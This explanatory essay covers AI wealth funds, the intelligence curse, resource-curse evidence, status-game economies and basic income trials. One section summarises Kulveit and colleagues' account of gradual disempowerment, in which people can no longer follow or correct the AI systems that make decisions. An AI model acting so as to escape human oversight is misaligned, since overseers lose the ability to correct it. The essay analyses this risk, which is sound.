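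Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an early plan of this kind in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute both to all adult citizens. Altman assumed that companies and land would roughly double in value within ten years, and estimated that each adult would then receive about $13,500 a year. The payment is this large because the plan covers land and all large companies, whereas the 2026 proposals concentrate on AI companies.

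OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026, proposing a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to the government. In July, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) put the stake under discussion at 5%. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute a similar share to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Such gifts depend on the companies' goodwill, and Tech Times reported in June that Anthropic was not taking part.

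Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, would make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large under the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on June 18, 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock, worth about $7 trillion at June's valuations. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public's stake would be in those operations.

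A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Shortly before Sanders introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that the government would also get equal representation on company boards.

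The fund would initially pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 a person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the proposal also provides for spending on housing and other public needs, and every dollar spent that way would reduce the payments. The table shows what funds of different sizes could pay to 340 million people at the same rate.

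| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The US government's stake in Intel, October 2026 | $41 billion | $6 |
| A 5% stake in the companies that the Sanders bill covers | $0.7 trillion | about $100 |
| The Sanders fund | $7 trillion | about $1,000 |
| A fund that could pay for a basic income | $163 trillion | $24,000 |

The Sanders fund would have to grow 23-fold to provide a basic income of $24,000. That would take about 17 years if the fund grew by 20% a year after making its payments, or 33 years at 10%. So the bill offers a useful supplement to wages, but anyone who lost their job in the first decade would need other support. Sanders presents the fund as a way to eventually pay for a decent standard of living if AI companies continue to grow rapidly.

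Even the first payments might be hard to keep up. AI companies that reinvest everything they earn pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to 25% in about 14 years. The commission would also lose votes as the fund sold shares. It could tell companies to pay dividends instead, but they would then have less to invest in growth.

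Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The payments would still shrink with the fund. The value of a stake in a single company can swing widely. The US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the stake peaked at $61 billion and fell to about $41 billion within weeks.

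Investors might also doubt that the tax would happen only once. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a surprise tax on existing capital is efficient in theory, because nobody can avoid it by investing less. But they consider it impractical, since governments would be tempted to repeat it and owners would call it expropriation. If investors expected another 50% tax, they would put less money into new AI companies. Some people who worry about AI risk might welcome lower investment, though it would also reduce the fund's value.

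### What Washington has done so far

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on the Sanders bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January unless both pass it first. Sanders could introduce it again in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. But it usually takes 60 votes to end debate there, and President Trump could veto the bill. Democrats have so far talked more about investigating technology companies than about owning them.

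The White House has been buying shares in companies without creating a fund for citizens. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, a critical account from a free-market think tank, claims that Trump wanted a sovereign wealth fund, but his administration found it would need Congress's approval and then started making deals with individual companies instead. The institute counts 41 companies, though 22 of the deals had only been announced as of November. The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon explicit authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

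In June, Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes. By the end of November, discussion had turned to the chipmaker Nvidia. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump would have "loved" to own part of the company but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. CBS also quotes a Cato analyst who objects to the government being both regulator and shareholder.

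The deals are small compared with the cost of a basic income. Mint puts total spending on them at around $30 billion, which would be enough for a single payment of less than $100 to each American. They are mainly meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the reports mention no plan to pay citizens a dividend from them.

### Would automation run out of customers?

David Shapiro (daveshap) expects automated firms to run out of customers with wages to spend. If he is right, owners of capital have their own reason to pay for a basic income.

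Spending can also come from income other than wages. When a company sells something for $100, all of that money becomes somebody's income, as wages, profit, rent or tax. Suppose automation cuts wages from $60 to $10 and raises profits from $40 to $90. Total spending stays the same if the owners spend the extra $50, on yachts or new data centres for example, or if the government taxes it and spends it on public services or weapons.

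Owners tend to save more of their income than workers do, so consumer spending would probably fall if income shifted from workers to owners. Total demand would fall only if nobody borrowed those savings to invest. So far, companies have been eager to invest in AI. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report which found that AI investment raised US GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. In the later stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems could replace people as the main buyers.

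Shapiro's spiral could still happen for a while. If companies laid off workers faster than investment grew, shops would lose customers, and their suppliers would cut back too. Central banks could respond by lowering interest rates, and governments by borrowing and spending, so rapid automation might cause a slump but wouldn't inevitably do so.

Owners as a group also wouldn't profit from paying their customers, and would break even at best. Suppose people have no wages, and the government takes $100 from owners and gives it to people who spend it all on the owners' products. If the factories were idle, the owners get their $100 back and break even. If the factories were already busy, they have to make food and clothes for other people instead of things the owners wanted, so the owners are worse off. Owners of supermarkets would still gain from such payments, while owners of data centres,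 who sell mostly to other companies, would pay much of the cost and get little back.

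## What would make governments and owners answer to people whose work they do not need?

Owners as a group gain nothing by paying for a basic income, so somebody would have to make them pay, and most proposals give that job to the government. But the government would then be supporting people who no longer staff its offices, serve in its army or earn the wages it taxes, and it would need a reason to keep doing so.

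Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than to their kindness. A forum essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, argues that AGI could end this arrangement. Earlier machines multiplied what a worker could produce, so factory owners still needed workers, but AGI would replace the workers. In the essay's scenario, 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and any basic income paid out of their profits would depend on their kindness.

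### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and skilled, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies likewise look after staff who are hard to replace, which is why Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry.

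Drago and Laine argue that once AI does the work, schools no longer pay for themselves, so governments lose their financial reason to fund them. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to do worse than others. People often object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want them, but somebody still has to fund the school.

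One chapter, which began as an essay by Laine about money and ambition after AGI, adds a second worry, that power would stay with whoever held it when AGI arrived. Money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today. Brilliant scientists are rare, a rich investor may not recognise one, and the best often care more about their own projects than about pay. But anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI scientist. Money would then matter more than it does now and talent without it less, so people could no longer rise by starting a company or making a discovery.

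Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* reads Laine's essay mainly as a prediction that today's wealth inequality would last forever, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and all fortunes would grow at the same rate. But inequality and neglect are different problems. Laine's own best case is a richer and more unequal version of Norway, where nobody can rise very far but everybody lives well. Neglect is the greater danger for a post-labour society because it threatens the payments people would live on.

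Drago and Laine also suggest how to tell whether the curse has begun. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments elsewhere came to depend that heavily on AI companies, they would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could earn a living.

### The ruler's choice

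It is easier to see what the argument depends on if you write it as a sum. Suppose a ruler cares only about money and staying in power, and is deciding whether to spend an extra $1,000 on a citizen. The ruler's return is

Return = t × E + v × P + r × P

where t is the tax rate and E is the extra income the citizen earns because of the spending. P is how much staying in power is worth to the ruler, divided by the number of citizens. The spending lowers the risk of losing an election by v, and the risk of losing power in a revolt by r. A selfish ruler spends the money only if the return is more than $1,000.

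In an example with invented numbers, a ruler spends $1,000 on a citizen's schooling, which raises the citizen's lifetime earnings by $3,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $900. Staying in power is worth $20,000 per citizen to the ruler. The spending cuts the risk of losing an election by 1 percentage point, worth $200, and the risk of a successful revolt by half a point, worth $100.

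| Return on $1,000 of schooling | Today | AI does the work | AI also does the policing and fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on extra earnings | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| Votes | $200 | $200 | $200 if elections still decide who rules, otherwise $0 |
| Avoided revolt | $100 | $100 | Close to $0 |
| Total | $1,200 | $300 | About $200 or close to $0 |

Automating work removes the first term, because schooling no longer raises anyone's wages. The third term doesn't have to fall at the same time. Strikes lose their force, but a government still depends on human soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this protects people in two ways. If a government badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Replacing them with machines that obey the government removes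 both protections, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it starts.

Weapons have changed the relationship between rulers and people before. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and they ruled. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine expect cheap drones to strengthen governments, though drones could conceivably help rebels too, as iron did. Much would depend on who controlled the factories and the software.

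The sum also shows how much depends on votes, and votes could become more valuable. If AI made the country ten times as rich, power might be worth $200,000 per citizen. Cutting the risk of losing an election by 1 percentage point would then be worth $2,000, so even a selfish politician would spend the $1,000. But the politician would also have ten times as much to gain by rigging the election. Today the main obstacle to that is other people, such as the officials who count votes and the soldiers who would refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If machines replaced them and obeyed only the president, winning the vote would no longer guarantee a change of government.

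Many real rulers would help people without getting anything in return, but competition could make this difficult. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI companies to pay for a UBI could fall behind its rivals. In the automated economy from the previous section, a payment of $24,000 took about 13% of output. A rival that spent that 13% on data centres and weapons instead would probably pull ahead, though a country with a large lead could afford to be generous for a long time.

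Owners face a similar choice, with profit in place of tax revenue. They aren't elected, so once they can do without people as workers and customers, almost nothing except the law holds them to account. There is therefore less reason to rely on owners than on a democratic government.

### How people could lose influence without anyone planning it

In the intelligence curse, a few powerful people neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider process in which the powerful may lose control too. Ministers and company directors let AI systems make more of the decisions because the systems are faster and rivals are doing the same. Eventually, the people nominally in charge can no longer follow what the systems are doing, let alone correct it.

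The paper covers culture as well as the economy and the state. It describes beliefs and customs as spreading from person to person and competing for followers. A belief that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write most of what people read and also pass ideas to one another, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. The paper compares this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists can now reach more people than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

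The three systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. Suppose companies replace their staff with AI to keep up with competitors. More of the country's income then goes to those companies, which spend some of it lobbying against limits on automation and advertising its benefits. Voters who get their news and advice from AI systems become more used to the idea. The government comes to rely on company taxes and uses AI to draft its laws, which get longer and harder to understand. The next round of automation meets less resistance, and people can lose influence without anyone wanting them to.

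Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the links between economy, culture and state with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public opinion. Yet doctors, voters and courts eventually overcame the industry, and many governments restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those people still had influence, whereas people in an automated economy would be losing it. Still, the example shows that these links can also correct a problem, and the paper describes them as neutral towards human values.

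It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems can outbid them for land and energy. A generous basic income could prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as the payments kept up with prices, but it would do little about relative disempowerment.

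The paper gives no probabilities and argues from incentives and historical comparisons. It proposes ways to check whether the process has begun, such as measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. It also states that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### What oil does to governments

Rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil, are the closest real test of the theory. They depend less on taxing their people, as governments in an automated economy would. If the theory is right, they should treat their people worse than other states do.

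Drago and Laine begin with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. This is weak evidence for the theory, because untapped minerals bring the government no income and the World Bank blames the poverty on the country's long history of conflict and authoritarian rule. Comparisons of many countries are more useful.

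In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to compare how much each country relied on oil exports with how democratic it was, adjusting for income and other differences. Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. To explain this, Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, pays for stronger security forces, and makes a country rich without the changes in education and work that often lead people to demand a say in government.

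A comparison like this may confuse cause and effect. A country that was already a dictatorship when it found oil would fit the pattern even if oil made no difference. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. Some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

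In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect of oil had changed in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. Before then, much of the money never reached the rulers. If they are right, analysing the two periods together hides the curse. This matters for AI because the profits might go mainly to companies rather than to governments. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become rentiers themselves, collecting income from every business that uses their systems.

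In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler tested part of the theory through a public information campaign with nearly 1,900 people in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. She randomly assigned participants to receive a message emphasising either the taxes that paid for local government or its windfall income. Some also received information about how the government spent its money. People who received the tax message were more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politicians in office. But information about spending made people care about the misuse of windfalls too.

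The experiment took place in one district and measured how citizens behaved rather than how politicians responded. Even so, it suggests two cheap precautions for a post-labour society. The government could publish detailed accounts of its income from AI and how it spent the money. It could also raise some of its revenue through a visible consumption tax, so that people living on a basic income would still think of themselves as taxpayers. The tax might keep them interested in how the government spent the rest of its revenue, though it wouldn't make the government financially dependent on them, because it would be taxing money it had just paid out.

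### Why Norway and Oman did better than Equatorial Guinea

Some rentier states look after their people well. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had one autocrat in power for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

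Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. They expect rulers with oil money to keep as much as they can and to share it only when they fear losing power. Most of the Gulf monarchies faced such threats and responded by building welfare states. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a rebellion in the south when he came to power in 1970. The threat of revolt, which is the third term in the sum above, pressed these rulers to share their wealth, as elections do elsewhere.

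Drago and Laine doubt that an autocracy with advanced AI could be made to answer to people whose work it does not need. A ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI would make revolts easier to detect and defeat. Generosity can also have narrow limits. In the Gulf states, welfare systems serve citizens far better than the foreigners who do much of the work.

Norway, by contrast, has some of the highest living standards in the world, and its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. It already had a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and critical news media. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti suggests that existing democracy mattered elsewhere too. Most of the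 countries they studied became less democratic after they found oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

Institutions that existed before the wealth therefore seem to explain a lot. Norwegian politicians could not keep the oil money for themselves because voters, courts and journalists already had the power to stop them before the money arrived. This is encouraging for rich democracies, many of which had such institutions long before they had AI, but less so for other countries. According to figures that Drago and Laine cite, freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

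But Norway is only a partial precedent, even for rich democracies. If oil supplies 30% of state revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere, and much of that depends on Norwegians having jobs. The government also needs Norwegians to run the oil industry, the ministries and the army. Norway shows that a good democracy can manage a large windfall while its people still work, but no country has yet shown that a democracy can survive when it doesn't need their work at all.

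Two other differences between oil and AI make the intelligence curse look worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out or loses its value, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and make better use of its people's skills. AI would probably keep improving, so a government that depended on it for revenue would have less reason to diversify. Oil states also usually sell to foreign customers, whereas AI would change how the country's own economy produced things.

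### Could votes and generosity be enough?

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht compares three views of what would happen to people without economic leverage, the ability to withhold something that others need. On the most pessimistic view, democracy and welfare are a thin veneer over that leverage. On the most optimistic, people would share because they want to, as long as there is enough for everyone. Leicht prefers a middle view, which he calls the thick veneer. On this view, institutions would keep working for some time after full automation, but they would slowly decay, and people would no longer have the means to repair them.

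The optimistic view comes partly from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and wants to automate all work. According to Leicht, Mechanize argues that societies have given away a growing share of their resources through welfare and charity over the past few centuries, and that there is no reason to expect them to stop as AI makes them richer. AI would also make goods cheaper, so supporting everyone would cost relatively little.

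The historical trend is real. Leicht adds that it continued even as armies became smaller and more technological and governments depended on fewer people to fight for them. This is evidence against the thin veneer, because welfare kept growing while the threat of force from ordinary people weakened. But most people were still workers throughout that period, so the trend doesn't show what happens when their work is no longer needed either.

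He is less convinced that a decent life will be cheap. Products improve and become more expensive, and services that rely on people don't get cheaper the way manufactured goods do. In theory, living like a medieval peasant would cost very little today, but nobody sells that way of life. Our own standard of living could also become cheap in theory but no longer be sold.

The payments might be cut even if they cost little. Leicht's example is the United States, which cut its foreign aid even though the sums were small and the reported benefits large. This supports his point about generosity, but the people who lost the aid couldn't vote in American elections, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen to citizens who can.

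Pensioners are a better test because most of them do no paid work and would have little leverage if they went on strike, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Votes clearly give people some power even without work. However, pensioners have usually worked and paid contributions, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. Leicht thinks this kind of shared experience sustains welfare systems. People support unemployment insurance partly because they could lose their own jobs. After full automation, a small group with power and wealth might see everyone else as a separate class of freeloaders and question why it should pay for them.

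That danger is greatest if the small group can ignore elections. If it can't, the jobless majority could outvote it. But Leicht worries that governments would gradually stop responding to votes once nobody could back them up with strikes or boycotts. He doesn't say how long this would take, which makes his account hard to test. If he is right, a healthy democracy ten years after full automation would not prove the arrangement was safe.

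Leicht also rejects consumer spending and universal basic compute as sources of leverage. He argues that businesses as a whole don't need customers whose money comes out of taxes. Universal basic compute would give everyone a valuable share of computing power, but he thinks the owners couldn't stop anyone from taking it. Leicht would slow automation where institutions can't keep up, and use the time to design better ones. He doesn't think full automation is close, or even that current technology is heading towards it.

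### Giving people something to withhold

Drago and Laine propose to change the incentives themselves, in three ways that they call avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means protecting against AI disasters with technology such as better cybersecurity, screening of DNA orders and methods to control misaligned AI. They expect a disaster to make governments concentrate AI in a few hands, so they think this protection defends political freedom as well as lives. Democratising means strengthening institutions so that they keep responding to what citizens want.

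Of Drago and Laine's proposals, diffusing AI does most to restore the reasons for investing in people. Companies would first build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, each person would have AI agents that followed that person's goals and judgement and earned income for them. The state would tax that income, so it would again get revenue from its people. Drago and Laine would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. These bans conflict with proposals to give AI systems legal standing so that they have a stake in the existing order.

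They admit that the first stage can't last for ever, but in 2025 they hoped that people would have at least a few years. One reason was a forecast that AI would need almost seven years before it could reliably do software tasks that take a person a month. The forecast assumed that the length of the tasks AI could do doubled every seven months. METR, the research group that measures these lengths, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). At that pace, the wait would be about three years instead of seven, although the measurements cover well-defined software tasks and other work may take longer.

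The second stage has a deeper problem. A person's judgement can make their AI agent more productive only while automation is incomplete and the economy still needs that person. Once automation is complete, the person is just the legal owner of a machine that would earn as much without them, and the government could take the machine and lose nothing. Leicht raises the same objection to universal basic compute. Until then, diffusion could still help by spreading wealth and skills among more people, who would be harder to dispossess than a population that had never owned anything.

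*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving everyone a piece of the cryptographic key needed to command the AI systems, because ordinary shares would give people no real control if only a few people commanded those systems. For example, any 60 million of 100 million pieces could be enough to unlock the systems. No single person could then bring the country to a halt, but 41 million people could do so by withholding their pieces, much as workers can by withholding their labour in a general strike.

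The essay doubts that such a system would be easy to build, and some difficulties are obvious. Poor people might sell their pieces, and a government could force people to hand theirs over or secretly build another AI system without the lock. But the idea addresses the right problem, since it gives people power over the machines as well as a share of the income they produce.

A UBI alone would not make governments answer to people whose work they do not need. A government would have even less reason to hand out cash than to fund schooling, because after automation it would get nothing back from the cash except votes or protection from revolt. Kulveit and colleagues add that a UBI would make people more dependent on the state. Today, someone who criticises the government can usually find an employer that doesn't care. If the government supplied almost everyone's income, it could threaten to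 stop a critic's payments, and the critic would have nowhere else to earn a living.

A UBI would still have political benefits in a working democracy. It would create an enormous group of voters with a common interest in defending it, and people who can afford food and rent have more time to organise. In an autocracy with automated police, the ruler could withdraw it at any time. So a UBI can give people something to live on, but whether they can rely on it depends on who controls the police, the army and the counting of votes. People are much better placed to settle who has that control, and to make the promise of an income binding, while others still need their work.

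## What would take the place of work in people's lives?

Even a reliable income would not replace the status, routine and shared purpose that people get from work. A post-labour society would have to provide these another way. It would also need people to keep up skills such as surgery and farming in case the machines failed.

Some writers hope that ambition can take the place of paid work. Delaflor, in *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one*, would guarantee everyone food, shelter, healthcare and energy, and leave work to people who want meaning, innovation or status. Beyond Singularity describes in more detail what people would do all day, in a design called the Game Culture Civilization. The design comes from a little-discussed, pseudonymous LessWrong post from 2025, but it is specific enough to test, and other plans that rely on status would face many of the same problems.

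### The Game Culture Civilization

In this design, a universal basic income covers basic needs, and people compete for status instead of money. They earn status through games, creative work and solving difficult problems. A game here is any voluntary activity with rules, goals and feedback, so a chess tournament, a surgery course and a contest to design a bridge would count. Status brings recognition, and perhaps some influence or limited access to luxuries.

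People choose between three roles. Players take part in the games. Creators design the games or produce art and science, and they also criticise the system so that it keeps adapting. Observers do neither and still receive the UBI. Beyond Singularity insists on this last role because if people lost their income for refusing to play, playing would in effect be compulsory work.

| Kind of game | What players do | What it is for |
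|---|---|---|
| Pure games | Practise medicine, farming or basic engineering without AI | Keeping skills alive in case AI fails |
| Hybrid games | Work on tasks together with AI | Learning to use AI well |
| Development games | Compete or cooperate on research and inventions | New knowledge |
| Safety games | Rehearse AI failures and look for dangerous behaviour | Preparedness, with high status for those who find problems |

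To prevent a permanent elite, the system would rotate status or reset it from time to time. It would add some randomness so that nobody could fully predict or manipulate the results, and "anti-games" would reward people for attacking the rules. Beyond Singularity also suggests that the system might calm the race to build AI and help people oversee AI, but the system would first have to work as a way of life.

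The post lists several weaknesses in its proposal. People might manipulate the status system or form new elites anyway. Status might not motivate enough people to practise mundane skills for decades, and observers might become apathetic. The transition from today's economy would be immensely complicated. The design also assumes that engineers have already made AI reasonably safe.

### A ranking of ten people

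If a factory doubles its output, everyone can have more of what it makes, but not everyone can have more status, because a ranking has only one first place.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) write that people who work hard for status harm everyone they overtake. Suppose ten people play the same game, and Dana practises hard and climbs from seventh to third. The four people she overtakes each drop one place, so together they lose as many places as she gains. If all ten instead practise for an extra ten hours a week and improve equally, their ranks stay the same despite the 100 extra hours of practice a week.

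The 100 hours may still have been useful. If the competition is in first aid, the town now has ten better first-aiders, even though their ranking hasn't changed. The best argument for a status economy is that people may produce something useful while competing for status, even though the total amount of status can't grow.

Having many games also helps, because people can care most about the one they are best at. The table shows what happens if the ten people play several games and how well someone does in one is unrelated to how well they do in the others.

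| Number of games | Average best place | Chance of never reaching the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3% |

With ten games, almost everyone is good at something. Fewer people would be in real life, because a fit person tends to do well at many sports and someone with a good memory at many quizzes. A game also brings status only if other people care about it. The best competitive beekeeper will be famous only among beekeepers if nobody else follows the sport. That may be enough for a happy life, but because audiences decide which games bring status, status is less likely to direct people towards whatever society needs.

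### When reputation becomes a score

A status economy would need scores in a country of millions, where people can't know who the good doctor is as they do in a village. People change their behaviour to improve a score, so a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

In medicine, for example, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients in the 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that doctors and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients. Overall, patients were worse off, especially the sickest. Those doctors still had salaries and professional ethics to consider. The score would matter more in a status economy, because it would be most of what people competed for.

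Safety games would be particularly easy to abuse. If players gain status for finding faults in AI systems, someone who helps maintain a system could plant a fault for a friend to report. Players could also report hundreds of trivial faults instead of spending a year on one that might be dangerous.

The obvious way to cheat in pure games is to use AI. Online chess sites already have to look for players who secretly consult a program. Cheating at chess harms only the opponents, but someone who cheated at a medical game would have the status of a competent doctor without being one, and patients might find out only when the AI stopped working.

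People with high status can also become a lasting elite, and resetting status to prevent this has drawbacks. Suppose everyone earns 10 points a year. If points last forever, someone with 30 years' experience has 300, and an equally good newcomer will never catch up. If points lose 10% of their value each year, the veteran levels off just below 100, and the newcomer reaches 65 after ten years. If points lose half their value each year, the newcomer has almost caught up after five years, with 19 points to the veteran's 20. But then a parent who takes a year off to look after a baby loses half their status, and hardly anyone has a reason to spend a decade learning something difficult.

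A reset also leaves winners with their friends and fame, and successful creators may keep the job of writing the rules. These creators could easily favour the games they are good at without breaking any rules.

Money would probably return as well. In Beyond Singularity, status buys limited access to scarce things, such as a house by the sea, so it is already a kind of money. O'Brien (2026), in *The Omni-Game Economy*, describes how players of the online game World of Warcraft collect virtual gold and sell it for dollars on a grey market, which persists even though the company that runs the game forbids it.

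O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that companies or billionaires pay people to play games of every kind, from slaying dragons to walking nature trails, and that a full-time player should earn enough to live on. He chooses games that are economically useless because a machine would take over anything useful. Pure games are an exception. They have a practical use, but machines can't play them for us because their purpose is to have people who can manage without machines.

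O'Brien's plan also shows why it matters that observers keep their UBI. He concedes that whoever controls the games would control the players, and offers this as one reason a billionaire might fund the games. He hopes that rival games would compete for players, so people could leave a bad operator. But an operator who doesn't need the players' work loses little when troublesome players leave. In the Game Culture Civilization, a player who fell out with the organisers would lose status but could still pay for food, as long as someone else controlled the UBI.

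### What people did with extra cash

The Game Culture Civilization assumes that people with a secure income will look for challenges. The best recent evidence on what they do comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose households earned about $29,900 a year on average. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

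According to the paper's 2025 revision, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less on average. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or roughly 5%. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers had them keep time diaries on a phone app, and could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but were not significantly more likely to start one. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, though this result was too uncertain to rely on. Recipients were happier in the first year, but the difference had faded by the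 second.

Cash alone didn't turn many people into players or creators, which is mild evidence against the Game Culture Civilization. But nobody offered them games with rules, teammates and an audience, and an extra hour or two a week is too little time to learn something as demanding as surgery.

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58 a basic income of €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. For most of them, the money replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, so the experiment tested the effect of removing the conditions on people's benefits rather than giving them more money.

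Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen reported in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that basic income recipients worked as much in the first year as other unemployed people, although taking a job now paid much better. In the second year they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. But the government changed the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, so the basic income may not explain the difference.

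In a survey near the end of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and they may not have been typical. If the difference is real, it suggests that people feel better when officials don't check whether they deserve the money.

### A job in a refugee camp

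Neither trial compared receiving money with having something to do. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, men and women aged 18 to 45. They randomly assigned one group to a job carrying out surveys, another to a weekly payment of equal value without a job, and a third to serve as a control. Bangladesh doesn't allow the refugees to take formal jobs, so many of them had nothing to do.

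The job improved people's psychological and social wellbeing substantially more than the cash did. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that the cash didn't improve wellbeing at all, even though each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. Men got most of the benefit from the job. When the researchers offered those with jobs the chance to keep working for a while without pay, 66% were willing.

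Few people in a refugee camp have jobs, so in that respect a camp is closer to a post-labour society than Texas is. The result supports the idea that an income isn't enough. It also suggests that people will take up an organised activity without needing the money, as the Game Culture Civilization requires. But the refugees had lost their homes, and they couldn't move freely or choose other ways to spend their days. People with money, a home and other things to do might value a survey job much less.

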